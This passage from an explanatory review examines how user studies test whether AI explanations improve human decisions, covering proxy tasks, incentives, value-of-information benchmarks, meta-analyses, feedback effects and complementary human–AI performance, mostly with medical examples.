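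The idea behind the charts is still reasonable, because information about bias is relevant to anyone who cares about it. But knowing that a model is biased against a group doesn't tell a parole board which recommendations to reject. To correct for the bias, the board would also need to know how often the model is wrong about members of that group in cases like the one it is deciding.

### When the picture of the person is wrong

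To supply what someone lacks, a designer has to know or guess what that person already has. The highlights in the first house-price study were based on guesses that other participants had made beforehand, and the exercise study used a formula for the typical layperson, so neither was based on the individual participant.

An average of many people's decisions can fail to describe any one of them well. Suppose half the physicians in a hospital overlook a patient's medical history and the other half overlook the blood tests. In their pooled decisions, both would appear somewhat neglected. A display with room for one reminder would tell half the physicians something they already knew. Buçinca and colleagues found that laypeople's choices of exercise varied widely, and they suggest building a separate model for each person.

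Their experiment gives some idea of how much predicting people's choices more accurately would help. One group saw explanations that compared the AI's choice with a random exercise instead of one they were likely to choose. This group later scored 41% on their own, compared with 47% for those who had seen a likely choice, but the difference could be due to chance. Even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, so a poor guess did little harm. A random treatment for a patient would often be absurd, and explaining why it is wrong would waste the physician's time.

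Asking people for their choice first means the program doesn't have to guess it, but in the exercise study this didn't improve learning. People who received a contrast with their own choice also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a likely choice before deciding. Evaluative AI may avoid this problem, because the program also gives evidence in favour of what the person has in mind. The person still has to think of the right option or find it on the program's list.

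An accurate estimate of what the decision-maker lacks can also become outdated. If ComplLLM keeps reminding a physician to check for an enlarged heart, the physician may start checking without the reminder, which then adds nothing. A new vision model might also detect the enlargement. Guo and colleagues recognise both possibilities and suggest updating the estimate from time to time.

It is hard to measure what a physician lacks once they use the system every day, because they no longer make decisions without it. To get unaided decisions, the hospital would have to withhold the system's help in some cases, and if that help is good, some of those patients would get worse decisions.

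## How user studies test whether explanations help, and what they find overall

A hospital that tests explanations by withholding them from some of its physicians also has to choose what to measure. It could ask the physicians how useful the explanations are, see whether they can guess the model's output for a new patient, or count how many of their decisions are right. Ratings and guesses are easier to collect because nobody has to find out which patients had the disease. But a physician can like an explanation, or learn from it how the model behaves, without making better decisions.

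### Liking, guessing and deciding

Guessing the model's output is a *proxy task*, a substitute for the real decision in a user study. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues criticised such tasks in a 2020 paper, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. The guessing task favours explanations because a description of the model directly helps people predict its output.

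Ratings can be just as misleading. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study based on how some conferences assign papers to reviewers, where a model shortlists candidates and an organiser, usually short of time, picks one. To simulate this, participants matched a summary to one of several articles. Highlights from standard explanation methods made participants more confident, and most thought the highlights helped, but these participants made worse choices than people who saw only the model's scores.

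One example suggests why. Only the right article mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that passage. The researchers then designed highlights for this task that marked similar passages in the two documents. People did better with these than with the scores alone. The new highlights made the documents easier to compare, though they didn't explain the model.

The matching task was also a substitute, though a closer one than guessing the model's output, because participants made a choice that was right or wrong. Chen and Talwalkar's group could test the real job in fraud detection. They worked with Feedzai, a financial start-up, and asked professional fraud analysts to approve or decline past online purchases, for which Feedzai already knew whether there had been fraud. The analysts did no better with explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, another method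 of scoring inputs, than with the model's score alone. They could see the purchase details either way, so the explanations probably gave them few new facts.

The study was slow and hard to organise because the analysts had to take time from their normal work. As an easier first step, Chen and Talwalkar suggest training a program on the same information participants would see, including the explanation, and checking how well it predicts the right answer. At Feedzai, this simulation matched the analysts' disappointing results. A simulation can show that a display contains useful information, but not that people will use it. It can also miss a real benefit, because a program that already gets everything it can from the purchase details won't improve with an explanation, even if the explanation would help a hurried analyst.

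### What participants have to know

Even a count of right decisions can be hard to interpret if participants don't know enough about the task. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal reasoner with the same information could have found the best one. A study might fall short of this standard, for example, by asking people to predict whether defendants will reoffend without telling them how common reoffending is. In the later version of the paper, 10 of 39 studies met the standard, compared with 6 of 35 when Jessica Hullman announced the paper on a blog.

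When participants do have the information, researchers can ask where a decision went wrong. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, a biopsy is worthwhile above a 50% risk, and a patient has a finding that is 3.5 times as common in people with the disease as in others. The patient's risk is 60%, so the physician should order a biopsy. A physician who doesn't may have thought the disease much rarer than 30% (which Hullman calls prior loss), misread the display (receiver loss), combined the finding with the 30% incorrectly (updating loss), or known that the risk was 60% and still picked the wrong action (optimisation loss). A clearer chart could correct a misreading but wouldn't help a physician who has the wrong threshold.

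Hullman also found studies that told participants one scoring rule but analysed their answers with another, and studies that gave only some groups feedback after each decision.

Some researchers leave out details on purpose, so that participants will rely on their own experience as they would at work. Hullman rejects this defence, because people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work, and nobody knows the net effect of these differences. The objection is weaker for a simple comparison of two randomly assigned groups. If people with explanations get more answers right, the explanations helped with that task, whatever the participants believed about the payoffs. But when participants pursue different goals, their answers vary more, which makes a real benefit harder to detect.

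Participants also need a reason to try. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that recruited people through crowdwork sites. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed how payment might have affected the study, and 8 did not mention payment at all. This matters because people who earn little for a right answer may sensibly accept advice they suspect is wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who wants the highest payoff will accept an AI's answer when:

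AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of answering is worth 0.6 pence, the last term is 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 69% of the time on their own should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time.

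Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies on 180 people who classified distorted photographs under time pressure. One was a bonus for every right answer that people worked out themselves, and the other offered that bonus only when the AI was unsure. Accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the limited one. The researchers report both differences from the no-bonus group as significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably with 60 people per group. The general bonus had a much larger effect on behaviour, reducing how often people accepted the AI's answer directly from 51% to 13%. But many chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer, because that earned the bonus.

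### How much there was to gain

A study that finds no improvement may have tested a poor explanation, or it may have tested a good one on people who had little left to gain. Guo and colleagues, in their paper on the biopsy example, tell these apart in three steps:

1. Calculate the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case, which is its value of information, R(X) − R(∅).
2. Calculate how much of this people's own decisions leave unused. If D stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, this is R(X) − R(D).
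3. Randomly assign people to see the prediction with or without the explanation, and compare their average payoffs.

Before testing an explanation, the first step is to estimate how much the data could add to what people already know. Suppose the data about each patient could raise a physician's average score from 0.50 to 0.58, and an ideal reasoner could reach 0.57 from the physicians' decisions alone. The data would then add only 0.01 to the score achievable with what the physicians already know. A trial with these physicians could easily find no benefit from an explanation that would help people who knew less.

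If people start out doing worse than they would by making the same choice every time, their actual improvement can exceed the amount from the first step. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants how common each outcome is would also have helped them.

They applied the steps to two older experiments, one on fake hotel reviews and one by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews. The table shows the result of the third step, the change in accuracy when people saw an explanation.

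| Task | Explanation | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Beer reviews | Case for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Case for the top two answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Book reviews | Case for the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
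| Book reviews | Case for the top two answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The first two steps explain much of the contrast. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their own decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text. With beer reviews, people can easily tell whether a review is favourable, and most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what their decisions already reflected.

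The random highlights serve as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial, and few studies of explanations include one. The intervals for the real and random highlights overlap so much that the real ones may have helped no more than the random ones.

Guo and colleagues say that applying their method beforehand would have predicted the poor results for beer and book reviews. This is plausible, but people still misjudged more than one beer review in ten, so the reviews probably contained evidence they had missed. An explanation that pointed out this evidence could have helped even if it contained little information itself.

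The benchmarks are also inexact, because the researchers estimated them by grouping similar reviews, while participants read each review in full. A participant could in principle beat the supposed ideal by noticing a detail that the grouping had removed. Guo and colleagues say that a study should show participants the same simplified information used to estimate the benchmark, which the older experiments could not have done.

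They advise starting with a small group of people who see no explanations, finding out what information those people's decisions leave unused, and then choosing the explanations that supply the most of it. This is the approach behind the house-price highlights and ComplLLM, and it costs much less than a full study.

### An audit without people

Guo and colleagues also tried the three steps on an audit, in which someone has to judge whether a model learned from harmful data. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. The auditor saw a comment and one model's response to it, and had to say which model had produced the response.

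The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Another language model described each pattern in a sentence or two, and the auditor saw descriptions of one to five of the most important patterns. An ideal auditor would have gained from each of the first three patterns. With three, the explanations alone contained about 96% of the available value, and further patterns added almost nothing.

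The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, and no people took part. It was no more accurate with one or two patterns than with none, but it was 2, 3 and 4 percentage points more accurate with three, four and five patterns, respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor was using only a small part of what the explanations contained and might need training to use more.

That is a fair conclusion about Qwen3-14B, but a person might find five descriptions more confusing than three, or recognise a toxic pattern at once. Qwen3-14B also wrote the descriptions, so it may have used them more easily than a person would. The experiment demonstrates the calculation but does not establish whether these explanations would help a human auditor.

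### What the experiments show together

A single study can mislead because of an odd task or an unlucky sample, so researchers also pool studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations to average results about diagnostic accuracy with results about errors in prices. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

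The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose between set options, but 0.19 better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain could be due to chance, because it came from only 34 results.

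Neither AI explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work.

Explanations may still help despite this result. About half of the results came from experiments with explanations, but the analysis compares those experiments with others that used different tasks, models and participants. It also groups explanations that let people check an answer with those that only list the inputs behind it, so the average could hide a benefit from the first kind.

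The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

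This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The link is worth following up, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many study features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. They also report the link only for gains over people working alone. Explanations could produce such gains by persuading people to accept more answers from an AI that outperforms them, as seems to have happened with the fake hotel reviews.

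### Geneticists and facial photographs

In the newer analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from crowdworkers may not apply to professionals. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested 31 medical geneticists, who often use a patient's face as a clue to a rare disease. Each looked at 18 photographs and chose between five genetic syndromes and "unaffected", first alone and then with a model's probabilities. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw a heat map of the face and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth influenced the model.

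The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about 12 and wrong about 6. The table shows how the geneticists' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the model's output.

| Photographs | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Model wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All | +5.6 | +3.1 |

Explanations made no significant difference. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 7, so the explanations could have been harmful, useless or somewhat helpful. But they clearly didn't stop the model's mistakes from misleading people, which is what explanations most need to do.

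The explanations may have made the geneticists more cautious. When the model was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among those who saw explanations and by 0.06 among the others. For one photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome, the model assigned 89.5% probability to a different condition. The heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw the map had less confidence in the wrong answer, but more of them switched to it.

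The geneticists rated the probabilities as useful but the heat maps, on average, as unhelpful, and more than a third gave the heat maps the lowest possible score. The intensive-care clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with a SHAP chart, but their decisions hardly changed either.

### Learning from the outcome

In most of these experiments, participants never find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how much chance participants had to learn in the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a group that was told the right answer after each decision.

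Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, between the performance of people with AI and that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Results included | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

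Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is.

There is good reason to expect this, because people who get feedback over many decisions can learn how often the model is right when it gives a particular kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues proposed adding these error rates to the display.

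The evidence for this idea is limited. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and their interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the features recorded in the original review and found that the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they agree that only an experiment can answer the question.

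On the other hand, the figures could understate what people learn, because most studies report only average accuracy over the whole session, including the decisions people made before they had learned anything. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions, people learned to follow a better AI over time only when the display contained signals that helped them do so.

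Physicians learn under worse conditions than study participants who see the right answer within seconds. A biopsy result may take days, and a patient who is sent home may never return. Feedback that comes late, or only for patients who had a biopsy, could mislead physicians about when to trust the model. A hospital could help by collecting outcomes and showing physicians how the model's past predictions turned out.

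### When the AI is better than the experts

Most of this research treats complementary performance as the goal, but it becomes harder to reach as AI improves. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 very hard cases, a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 40, and their mistakes are independent. The AI would then be right in 48 cases where the physician is wrong, and the physician would be right in 8 where the AI is wrong.

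To beat the AI, a physician choosing between the two diagnoses would have to overrule it correctly in more of those 8 cases than they overruled it wrongly in the 48. An explanation would have to be very good at revealing the AI's mistakes to make this possible, and even perfect choices would raise accuracy only from 80% to 88%.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses extreme cases to argue that complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. A physician who always defers to an AI that never makes a mistake can't achieve it, because nobody can do better than that AI, yet the resulting diagnoses are perfectly reliable. A physician who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time do achieve it if they are right 40% of the time together,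 but no patient should rely on them. The combination can also do well on average but worse for a particular group of patients.

The paper proposes keeping complementary performance as one piece of evidence about whether a patient, manager or regulator should trust the decisions that a person and an AI make together. A record of doing better together than either does alone suggests that each corrects some of the other's mistakes. A patient would also want to know whether the system has been tested on similar people, whether its errors are acceptable by medical standards, and whether anyone monitors it after an update. A small gain in accuracy also may not justify doubling the time that physicians spend on each case.

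This demotion is sensible, though a hospital must still decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Testing an explanation still requires a comparison with the prediction alone. Complementary performance instead shows whether the hospital should have a person choose the diagnosis at all.

A person can also contribute without making the final decision on every case. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined several people with several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses in a study of written cases, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. Combining separate answers doesn't require anyone to judge when the AI is wrong. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together also compared more favorably with the stronger of the two alone when they handled different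 parts of a task, although few experiments have tested this directly.

Diagnosis is also only part of the decision. A study that scores only the diagnosis doesn't measure whether the physician finds out how a patient weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.
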